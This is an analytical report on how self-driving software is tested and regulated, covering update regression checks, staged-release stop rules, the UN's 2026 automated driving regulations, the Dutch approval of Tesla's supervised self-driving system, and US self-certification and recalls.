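The total number of failures is a poor summary of these tests because it can hide new failures. Suppose the old release crashed in 100 of 13,000 scenarios and the new one crashes in 90. The update may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 30 new ones. If each of those 70 changes was equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of improvement. The 30 new failures need individual review, because one of them may be common on real roads.

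Engineers who see the same scenarios before every release tend to train the network until it passes them. A developer can reduce this problem by hiding some scenarios from the training team and replacing them regularly.

Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo compares each release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases and links the differences to particular engineering changes. Waymo also uses driving data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant". For a retrained network, that relevance needs evidence, and the statistical case for an update depends heavily on it.

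### Staged release and stop rules

An operator can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few cars first. Suppose the old release had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, about Waymo's rate, and the operator will withdraw the new release if it reaches a fixed number of injury crashes.

| Miles on the new release | Withdraw it after | Chance of withdrawal if the rate is unchanged | Chance of withdrawal if the rate has tripled |
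|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 injury crashes | 3% | 35% |
| 5 million | 8 injury crashes | 3% | 82% |

The operator would probably not detect a threefold increase in injuries during the first stage. A longer stage would probably reveal it, but unless the operator withdrew the release early, it would cause about 10 injury crashes over 5 million miles instead of 3 or 4. The operator therefore needs leading indicators as well as injury counts, even though these indicators are less closely linked to harm.

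Some events should stop a release without any statistical test. The Cruise crash in which a car dragged a pedestrian was one of these, because every car with that software had the same fault. Waymo's monitoring team can recommend suspending all or part of the service, and Zoox says it may restrict, pause or ground its fleet. Neither company's account gives the number or type of events that would trigger these actions. A rule written in advance is more reliable than a decision made after a crash, when managers have strong commercial reasons to treat the crash as an exception.

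### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually set out to show that a system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has raised this objection for years. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Developers whose cars have driven millions of miles without incident could easily assume their system is safe for the same reason.

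Safety cases can also become a formality. *A Scalable Framework* notes that engineers sometimes write the safety argument to document decisions they have already made.

Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter this by requiring engineers to look for defeaters and refute them. This helps only if they look for serious ones. *A Scalable Framework* lists both confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining problems. A developer could have a separate team argue that the car is unsafe, and give that team access to the raw data and the right to take its objections directly to the board.

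At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop or run the company's safety methods write the safety case, the people responsible for those methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This division of work should catch some errors that writers would miss in their own work, but Waymo employs all of these people and has a financial interest in the outcome.

Waymo also sets its targets before each evaluation, so that nobody can choose a pass mark after seeing the results. Publishing those targets in advance would let outsiders confirm that Waymo had kept to them.

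## The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

Waymo and Zoox decide for themselves what goes into a safety case and how much of it outsiders can read. Under rules that a United Nations body adopted on 24 June 2026, a government can demand the safety case, question it and test the car before it goes on sale.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which meets in Geneva, adopted two instruments with nearly the same technical content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both apply to automated driving systems in cars, buses and lorries. Supervised systems such as Tesla's come under UN Regulation No. 171 instead.

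### Two treaties and their legal effect

The World Forum needed two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. Most countries in the 1958 Agreement use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 Agreement, under which countries share technical rules but not approvals.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
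| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who judges the vehicle | An approval authority, before sale | Depends on national law; in the United States, the manufacturer |
| Effect abroad | Other countries that apply the rule accept the approval | None; each country writes its own version |
| Status in early December 2026 | Draft, open to objections | Adopted, but binding only through national law |

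The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of No. 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. The draft becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. If fewer members object, they could only exempt themselves. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected start.

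A successful objection looks unlikely. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the rules, names Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States as supporters in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). But a country that votes for a GTR such as No. 26 still has to put it through its own rule-making process, which may end in a different rule or none. The American delegate said in January only that her country would publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks these negotiations.

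Older vehicle rules also assumed that every car has a driver. By March 2026, expert groups had drawn up 93 proposals to amend them.

### The multi-pillar method

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the World Forum received a plan in November 2023 to build both instruments on the work of two expert groups. FRAV had worked out what an automated driving system must be able to do, and VMAD had developed the New Assessment/Test Method, usually called the multi-pillar method, to check it. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the vehicle-security supplier AUTOCRYPT, lists the method's sources of evidence as simulation, track tests, public-road tests and technical assessments.

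The method combines different kinds of validation because each leaves different gaps. *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, says, "No single validation method is sufficient".

That reasoning is sound, but the pillars are not fully independent, because developers often use the same scenario catalogue for simulation and track tests. If nobody has thought of a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole, that scenario will be missing from both, and only driving on real roads can reveal it.

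### What an applicant has to show

Suppose the developer of the one-city robotaxi in the earlier safety-case example applies for approval under No. 185. Much of the detail on how an authority would judge the application comes from a draft Guidance and Interpretation Document, which adds no legal obligations. The working group hopes the World Forum will adopt the document in March 2027.

The authority audits the company's safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, auditors look for a safety policy that sets out the company's principles, recognises the risks of its work, describes who is responsible for safety and explains how staff take part. In July 2026, drafters proposed making some of this guidance less demanding. They suggested replacing "effective communication channels" with "the existence of communication channels". An auditor can quickly confirm that engineers have a channel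 for reporting safety concerns, but needs much longer to find out whether managers act on those reports, which is more important.

The developer must also show that its test methods are credible. One late change to the GTR, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A developer that uses a generative world model might report that image quality drops in long runs. This helps an assessor, but it does not measure how often the simulator passes a car that would crash on the road. In the earlier example, the car's real crash rate was seven times higher when 1% of simulated passes were wrong than when 0.1% were.

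Track and road tests come next. If the car crashes during the manufacturer's tests, the draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs calls for a root cause analysis. If the driving system contributed to the crash, the manufacturer must provide evidence that it has dealt with the causes before approval.

Such evidence is harder to produce for an end-to-end system. The developer may be able to show only that, after retraining, the car no longer crashes in a simulation of the event. The network may have learned to judge distance better, or only to be careful at that junction. The assessor has to decide whether the simulation result is enough.

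Under the guidance, test participants should also resemble the people who will use or encounter the car, so a group made up only of engineers is not enough. It encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants. It does not require test laboratories to be accredited.

### What the text asks about scenarios and coverage

The safety case combines this evidence. Overall, a system must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and at least match a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

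Paragraph 7.3.2.14 of No. 185 requires the manufacturer's safety concept to set out its "approach to scenario selection", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. The selected scenarios are meant to cover "the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that the system will meet.

The wording requires the manufacturer to describe an approach but not to prove that it worked. It covers only reasonably foreseeable situations, so it leaves out the unknown hazards that ISO 21448 places in area 3. The scenario evidence therefore cannot by itself show that the total risk is low.

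The draft guidance on paragraph 7.3.2.14 encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and why they chose that many. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an April 2026 revision removed a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size.

Another paragraph, 8.3.2.1.2, concerns how an assessor judges coverage. The European Commission proposed guidance that names four things to look at, together with the ways they depend on each other:

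- the operating environment
- the car's behavioural competencies, such as merging or giving way
- scenario types
- compliance with traffic rules

A footnote acknowledges that no single one of these can robustly document coverage.

The mention of dependence is important because tests can cover every entry on separate lists but miss most combinations of those entries. Suppose a developer lists 12 environments, 20 competencies, 35 scenario types and 15 traffic rules. As few as 35 well-chosen tests could include every entry at least once, and the developer could report 100% coverage of each list. But the lists form 126,000 combinations, so those tests would include less than 0.03% of them. Many combinations are impossible or harmless, and an assessor would have to judge which of the others matter.

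The rules set no percentage for coverage, no minimum number of scenarios and no maximum crash rate. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the rules do not prescribe a "single, bright-line performance metric". Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) predicts that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis "to ensure coverage of reasonably foreseeable conditions". An audit can expose gaps in that analysis, but it cannot guarantee that the analysis covers all such conditions.

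The definition of a road user affects what a developer has to consider. In May 2026, a delegate from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition. Other experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The working party postponed the decision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

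### The assessor's own tests

The assessor can run *confirmatory tests* to check the manufacturer's claims. Under the draft guidance, the choice of tests depends on the feature, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also choose tests that challenge specific safety claims, and may test inside the ODD, at its edge or beyond it. For the robotaxi, whose developer excludes snow, the assessor could check whether the car detects the first snowfall and stops safely. This test is valuable because an end-to-end network has no built-in check for snow.

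A small number of tests can miss a large error in the safety case. Suppose the developer claims the car fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters of some type, but the true figure is 1 in 100. An assessor who tests 50 such encounters chosen at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing even one failure. The assessor will usually do better by focusing on the weakest claims, but has to understand the system well enough to recognise them.

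The guidance also permits virtual confirmatory tests within the toolchain's capabilities. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the results will contain the same errors as the manufacturer's own evidence. An assessor could avoid this by repeating on a track some of the tests that the vehicle passed in simulation. The GTR's rules on confirmatory track tests apply only when someone conducts or requires such tests, so a country that adopts the GTR has to decide whether to make the tests compulsory.

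### Monitoring and updates after approval

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report safety events. The guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical events. An SAE engineering proposal is meant to clarify when a fault found in service amounts to an unreasonable risk. Its definition is circular because it requires that the fault, judged by its frequency and severity, present an unreasonable risk within the declared ODD. It also does not specify how many crashes of one kind are too many.

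Vehicles must also store data that investigators can use after a crash. The June changes to the GTR made it mandatory to record images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it. A car travelling at 14 m/s covers 98 metres in 7 seconds, so the recording would normally include the whole approach to a badly judged left turn. But to find out why a network chose its path, engineers would need to run the same software on all the sensor data it received. The recorded images may not be enough if the network also used radar, lidar or data from before the recording began.

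Software updates are the least settled part. A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers how manufacturers manage them. In type approval generally, a manufacturer has to return to the authority when a change affects what the authority approved. This requirement is easy to apply to a new parking function, but harder to apply to retraining an end-to-end network, which may change how the car behaves in any situation. The list of topics for the next phase of UN work includes "System updates and thresholds", so the drafters do not seem to have settled when an update needs a fresh assessment.

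### More detailed rules in Europe and China

The European Union already has a more specific rule. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets parameters for particular test scenarios, along with criteria for the safety concept, simulation tools and reporting once vehicles are in use. *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems*, by CCAM, a European partnership on automated mobility, calls it the first legislation in the world on approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles.

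It also suggests an acceptable risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, although a manufacturer may justify another measure. By the zero-failure formula, showing that a system meets this figure with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. No developer could drive that far before release. An assessor can still compare the figure with the rate predicted in a safety case and ask where that prediction came from.

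The Commission amended this regulation in March 2026. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring No. 185 into its approval system soon after adoption.

China plans more detailed rules than the GTR. Chinese officials led the drafting of the GTR's core content, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers level 3 and level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published it on 30 July 2026, and that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. The main additions, according to 刘 (2026) in *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*, are more detailed requirements for each level, more user training, and uniform test scenarios on top of the multi-pillar method.

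Uniform scenarios let an authority compare cars and reject a system that fails at something basic. They also make the authority less dependent on the manufacturer's choice of tests. But developers can train their networks to pass scenarios they know in advance. An authority could limit this by keeping the scenario types fixed and choosing new parameter values for each test.

### Japan's questions about end-to-end systems

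The UN rules contain no separate requirements for end-to-end systems. At a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, Japan asked whether to add some. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, Japan recognises that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the system reaches a decision, that a test may not give the same result twice, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash.

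The second concern directly affects approval tests. In the experiment on four research autopilots, InterFuser handled one merge safely in three of five identical runs and collided in the other two. An assessor who ran that test once would have had about a 60% chance of passing a car with a serious fault.

Japan proposed that countries and companies first identify the issues, then discuss them and consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and finally draft amendments.

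According to a later Japanese update in GlobalAutoRegs, governments and industry broadly agreed in their replies that No. 185 already works for end-to-end systems in general, that it is important to explain decisions and find the causes of crashes, and that end-to-end systems should not be a special case. Japan now wants to move to the second step and to explore explainability as a basis for crash analysis and repairs. That step may change No. 185 or only the guidance.

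A good practical reason not to write a special rule is that somebody would have to define which systems it covers. Waymo trains its driving model end to end but rejects the label, and other developers combine a learned planner with a separate safety layer. Companies would have an incentive to describe their systems in ways that avoid the extra requirements.

But a rule that applies to every design can still address Japan's concerns. It could require assessors to repeat each critical test several times, and developers to list every scenario that a system passed before an update but fails after it. Modular systems would have to meet the same requirements, usually with less difficulty. Explainability is a less reliable basis for a rule because a system's explanations may have little effect on its driving, as in the tests of vision-language-action models.

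### The Dutch proposal and the second phase

In an October 2026 presentation to the UN group on artificial intelligence, the Netherlands suggested a different approach, in which manufacturers would run an *AI management system*. An authority could audit it alongside their systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover training data, model development and testing, change control, and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this approach would avoid both product-specific AI tests and the re-approval of model updates.

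The proposal addresses a gap, because an authority cannot judge a retrained network without knowing what data went into it and how the company checked the result. It would also spare authorities from repeating a full assessment every few weeks. Dropping re-approval is harder to justify, because authorities would then rely on the company's process to stop bad updates. To show from the process's record alone, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of updates make the car less safe, a developer would need about 300 harmless updates in a row, which would take 25 years at one update a month. Auditing the process is therefore a reasonable addition to testing each update, but a poor replacement for it.

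These ideas now move to the second phase of the UN's work. The new drafting group must deliver its proposals by January 2029, decide by consensus, and keep the rules "performance based and technology neutral". Its topics include end-to-end systems, safety-case provisions, leading indicators and remote assistance. The group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems on the agenda. For now, Japan's three steps and the Dutch proposal are still under discussion, and No. 185 applies in the same way to single-network and modular systems.

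### How much depends on the assessor

The main objection to the UN approach is that the manufacturer chooses the claims, the scenarios and most of the evidence, while the assessor has no fixed pass mark. *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, a trade-press report by Holzer, calls the requirements for driving skill "manageable". A well-resourced company can produce thousands of pages, and two competent assessors could reach different decisions from them.

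Britain's September 2026 paper to the drafting group lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions that match no requirement. An authority could therefore follow every instruction and still fail to check something the regulation requires. Britain asks the group whether to align the assessment chapter with the rest, simplify it or remove it.

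Mutual recognition makes these weaknesses more serious. In January, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also apply to countries that accept an approval from abroad. Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. This avoids duplicate work, but it means that a car approved after one weak assessment can be allowed on the roads of many countries. Workshops that began in October 2026 and run until November 2028 are meant to make countries apply the rules more uniformly. They can recommend interpretations and suggest amendments, but they cannot overrule an authority.

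Guichard defends the rules by arguing that a common framework replaces conflicting national ones and gives manufacturers certainty after a decade of false starts. This benefits trade but does not answer the objection about safety. A better defence is that the obvious alternatives also have serious faults. Developers could train for a fixed list of test scenarios, and they could not meet a requirement to prove a very low death rate before release. A detailed rule about perception modules would fit a single network badly and might soon be out of date for every design. A safety case at least requires the manufacturer to state its assumptions, so that an assessor can challenge them.

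The approach is defensible if assessors can see raw results as well as summaries, understand how neural networks fail, and have the power and willingness to refuse approval when a central claim rests on unproven test coverage. The rules provide for an audit and confirmatory tests, but they cannot supply staff with the expertise to carry them out.

Access may be especially difficult when the carmaker buys its driving system from a supplier such as Wayve. In a paper for the October meeting, Britain and its approval agency considered approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model that uses the system. They also warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If a Wayve network caused a crash, the carmaker might have to explain a fault in software whose training data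 it had never seen.

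## Tesla's approval in Europe

On 10 April 2026, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, for motorways and city streets, although Tesla knows far more about this end-to-end system than any assessor does. The approval was the first in Europe, according to The Star's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* (2026). American drivers had already covered billions of miles with the system, but RDW warned that Tesla's European and American software versions are "not comparable one-to-one", so Tesla needed separate evidence for Europe.

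### The exemption route

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains how Tesla's system departs from existing law. Drivers using such systems must keep their hands on the wheel outside motorways, but Tesla's system allows hands-off driving on ordinary roads. It may also adapt its speed to surrounding traffic when the speed limit is uncertain.

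Other exemptions stem from the system's design. According to Traficom, the law is written for separate functions working in parallel and only partly fits a single end-to-end system. Where the law does not fit, the authority had to accept other proof of safety.

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 provides a way to approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. Ford used it for hands-off driving on motorways. It works as follows:

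1. The manufacturer shows a national authority that the technology is at least as safe, and protects the environment at least as well, as current rules require.
2. The authority grants a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
3. Other member states may recognise this approval while they wait for an EU decision.
4. The member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).
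5. If the vote succeeds, the European Commission adapts the law to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer can use the technology.

If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months, as Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

The fifth step makes the decision important beyond Tesla, because evidence about one company's system, most of it confidential, could lead to a general rule for hands-off driving in cities.

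### What RDW tested and what it published

Tesla approached RDW in November 2024, according to Nieuws.nl's *Reuters* (2026), and the two ran a joint test programme for about 18 months. Tesla contributed 1.6 million kilometres of driving on EU roads, over 13,000 rides with customers, over 4,500 track scenarios, and documents on more than 400 requirements, according to Electrek (2026). The driving figures are Tesla's own, according to EVXL's *RDW Confirms Tesla FSD (Supervised) Is in Its Final Review Stage* (2026).

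In June, after questions in the Dutch parliament, RDW described its own work in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW says it used its own test equipment and did not rely only on Tesla's data. Its staff checked whether Tesla's data was complete, verifiable and accurate, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. RDW says it cannot always give details, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

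| Part of the assessment | What RDW has stated | What its April and June statements omit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tests | More than 1,000 runs and 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, including busy cities and extreme weather | The scenarios, the pass limits and the number of failures |
| Driving data | 1.8 million km with FSD in Europe, compared with recent Teslas without FSD | Crash counts and the size of any difference |
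| Driver monitoring | Sensors check the driver's eyes and hands | Error rates and how quickly drivers took over |
| Use after approval | Monthly reports from Tesla instead of yearly ones | The reports, and what counts as a "relevant" incident |

Recent Teslas without FSD are a sensible comparison group because they are similar cars that must meet the same European safety rules. But 1.8 million kilometres (1.1 million miles) is too short a distance to show reliably whether a system is twice as safe as human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used for American drivers, people would have about two reported crashes over that distance, and a system twice as safe would have about one. The approval must therefore depend mainly on the tests, on indirect measures of safety and on the driver.

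RDW's own claim also became weaker. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it said only that the system was "at least as safe". The June wording is closer to the Article 39 test, which does not require an improvement in safety.

By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". At American rates, drivers would have caused about 11 reported injuries over that distance, so having none would be encouraging. RDW has not said that there were none; in late November it said only that it had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

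Neither RDW statement explains how much testing a retrained network would need before Tesla could install it in approved cars.

### The driver as the main safeguard

RDW approved the system for use with a driver who remains responsible and must be able to take over immediately. Sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has their hands free to take the wheel. An inattentive driver gets a series of warnings and, if these don't work, temporarily loses access to the system. RDW based its April claim of greater safety on this monitoring rather than on the network's driving.

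Traficom likewise describes the driver's supervision as the "primary means of risk management". The authority therefore has to show only that drivers will correct the network's mistakes in time, not that the network can handle every situation.

Traficom has been more open than RDW about how hard it could be for drivers to take over. Drivers must first move their hands to the wheel, which may be turning at that moment, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. If this takes an extra half second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres. In some situations the system reacts faster than a person can, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes. Traficom was particularly concerned about slippery roads and about overtaking where bends and hills block the view.

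Its overall opinion was still positive. It said the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver and copes with difficult weather. Finland recognised the Dutch approval in November (Vimal, 2026, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*).

A driver-monitoring camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not that the driver has understood that the car is about to pull out in front of someone. To measure that, testers would have to introduce errors without warning and record how often ordinary owners corrected them, preferably after months of uneventful use. RDW has not said whether it ran such a test.

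### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects to RDW's statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. It cites American research that found no convincing evidence that such systems prevent more crashes than automatic emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already do.

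ETSC asked how hands-off driving affects reaction times, whether the system detects a phone in the driver's hand, and how RDW assessed drivers' overreliance on the system after weeks or months of use. It also asked about driving at night, tests in other EU countries, and American investigations into how the system handles glare and red lights. In ETSC's view, the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation No. 171.

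RDW's June explanation covers some of this. Its comparison with recent Teslas suited ETSC's first question, because those cars already have the mandatory safety systems. However, RDW did not publish the result or give any reaction times. ETSC's request for this evidence is reasonable even if the system is safe, because other countries must decide whether to rely on RDW's judgement.

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also objects that an unelected committee could decide behind closed doors to allow hands-off driving in cities, on the basis of one national approval.

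### The Reuters investigations

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given regulators misleading American crash statistics. RDW and the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, rejected the claim, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW's use of European data supports their response, because its decision need not have depended on the American figures.

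In October, Reuters investigated the safety evidence Tesla had offered in Europe, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). Tesla had compared the crash rates of its professional engineers, who had driven less than a million miles with FSD, with those of ordinary owners, who had driven hundreds of millions of miles by hand. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters that the difference in mileage made it impossible to compare the crash rates.

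Tesla instead compared how often drivers honked, used their turn signals and braked hard. The researchers considered some of these poor measures of crash risk. Fewer hard stops could mean that the car anticipates hazards, but they could also mean that it fails to detect pedestrians and so doesn't brake for them. The choice of drivers can also skew the comparison, because a professional engineer may drive more carefully than an owner, with or without the system.

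The News International includes no reply from Tesla to these criticisms. Tesla did state in the fine print of its study that the results are not "causal estimates". But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that delaying the system in France "will result in deaths", a claim that would need a causal estimate to support it.

Reuters also obtained emails in which Tesla urged RDW to start testing quickly and disputed a €365,000 invoice for five months of work. RDW then reportedly offered to make its review less thorough. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers "objectively and independently". The emails do not prove that RDW lowered its standards, and RDW could address much of the suspicion by publishing its test criteria and results.

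### The speed limit that changed after approval

The system RDW approved in April let drivers set a speed margin of up to 50% above the limit, so the car could travel at up to 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. According to Traficom, the margin was meant to help when the system misreads the limit or other traffic is moving faster, but it also allowed deliberate speeding. Traficom warned that a deep-learning system may perform poorly in situations it wasn't trained on, and asked whether RDW had given enough weight to cars travelling unusually fast for their surroundings.

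On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far FSD may exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the top speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs 86% more distance to brake to a stop from 75 km/h than from 55 km/h.

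凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) adds that the margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW approved further restrictions on 16 November, including a requirement to hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Drivers also get earlier warnings when they stop paying attention.

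RDW had accepted the 50% margin after 18 months of assessment, and no published crash data explains the later cut. Germany had said it would support EU approval only with a 10% margin and a new name. Other countries therefore got a stricter limit than RDW had set, because Tesla needed their votes.

It is less clear whether the new limit is legally binding. RDW did not change the approval document and said the original approval still applied. This suggests that the 10% limit is part of Tesla's software rather than a term of the Dutch approval. The EU could make the limit binding by including it in its own decision.

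All these conditions are easy to check from outside the car. An inspector can set the margin to its maximum and confirm that the car stays at or below 55 km/h, but no test that simple could confirm that the network will recognise every pedestrian in low sun. The conditions reduce the harm the network's mistakes can do and make a driver more likely to catch them, but they provide no new evidence about how often the network makes them.

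### Where the member states stand

Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, said in October that he would push for fast approval across the EU, as Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. Germany had not itself recognised the Dutch approval, and Bilger said it would consider acting alone only if an EU agreement failed.

France initially said it would oppose the system in its existing form, citing speed and driver monitoring, and then announced its own tests. On 4 December, its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said France would vote in favour. His ministry has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely in France and respond promptly to feedback from French drivers.

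These two votes matter because Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population. If both had opposed the system along with Sweden and another medium-sized country, its supporters could not have reached 65% of the population. In October, Sweden was still among the countries concerned about speeding. Croatia had raised similar doubts before it approved the system. By early December, nearly a dozen countries, most of them smaller, had followed the Netherlands with national approvals.

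As of 5 December 2026, the committee has not voted. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the committee discussed the system at two earlier meetings and that its next meeting was moved from 1 to 7 and then to 15 December. The draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote. Musk expects approval in December. However, Jakobi reports that the Commission is still preparing a draft decision and has said in a letter that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval.

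## The United States: self-certification, crash reports and recalls

Tesla did not need approval like RDW's to release its system in the United States. Under American self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards if something is wrong. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags, but not how well software drives. A carmaker can therefore put an end-to-end network in a car that already meets the standards and sell it without showing the federal government any driving test results.

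States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California requires permits to test them and to carry paying passengers, while some other states require much less. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, wants Congress to create a pilot programme that would override this "patchwork of State laws".

### Cars without a steering wheel

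The equipment standards become an obstacle when a developer removes the driver's controls. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company needed an exemption to run it commercially. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists four legal grounds for an exemption, one of which is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet every standard. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

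Under the exemption's new structure, NHTSA sets operating terms to match what the system can do now and changes them later. This suits a learned system better than fixed terms would. NHTSA says that a manufacturer's request, for example, might lead to new terms, but it does not say whether retraining the network would.

Tesla began commercial Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026, after telling NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators are examining the technical data behind the certification and how far it depended on Tesla deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

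Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) quotes the government's view that the standard on stability control "assumes the presence of a human driver using a steering wheel". A lawyer could argue that such a standard does not apply to a car without a steering wheel, or that it prohibits the car. NHTSA has proposed excepting these cars from several standards, including those on windscreen wipers and defrosting, but had not finished changing the rules when Tesla certified the Cybercab. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's reading of the standards, Tesla would probably have to change the cars or apply for an exemption.

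For now, Zoox has to accept operating terms that NHTSA can tighten, while Tesla does not. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so they need no exemption either. The difference depends on the controls in the cabin, not on how well each network drives.

### From crash report to recall

Manufacturers must recall vehicles that have a safety defect, even if the vehicles meet every standard. This requirement is NHTSA's main power over driving software, but the agency first has to find the defect. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Before that, NHTSA learned of such crashes haphazardly, from news reports, local police or companies that volunteered the information.

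The table follows two investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) through the process.

| Step | What happens | Traffic violations | Degraded visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Companies report crashes and drivers complain | 58 incidents at opening | 4 crashes at opening |
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA requests data and looks for a pattern | Opened October 2025 | October 2024 to March 2026 |
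| Engineering analysis | NHTSA does deeper technical work | No upgrade announced | Open since March 2026 |
| Recall | The company files one, or NHTSA tries to force it | None announced | None announced |

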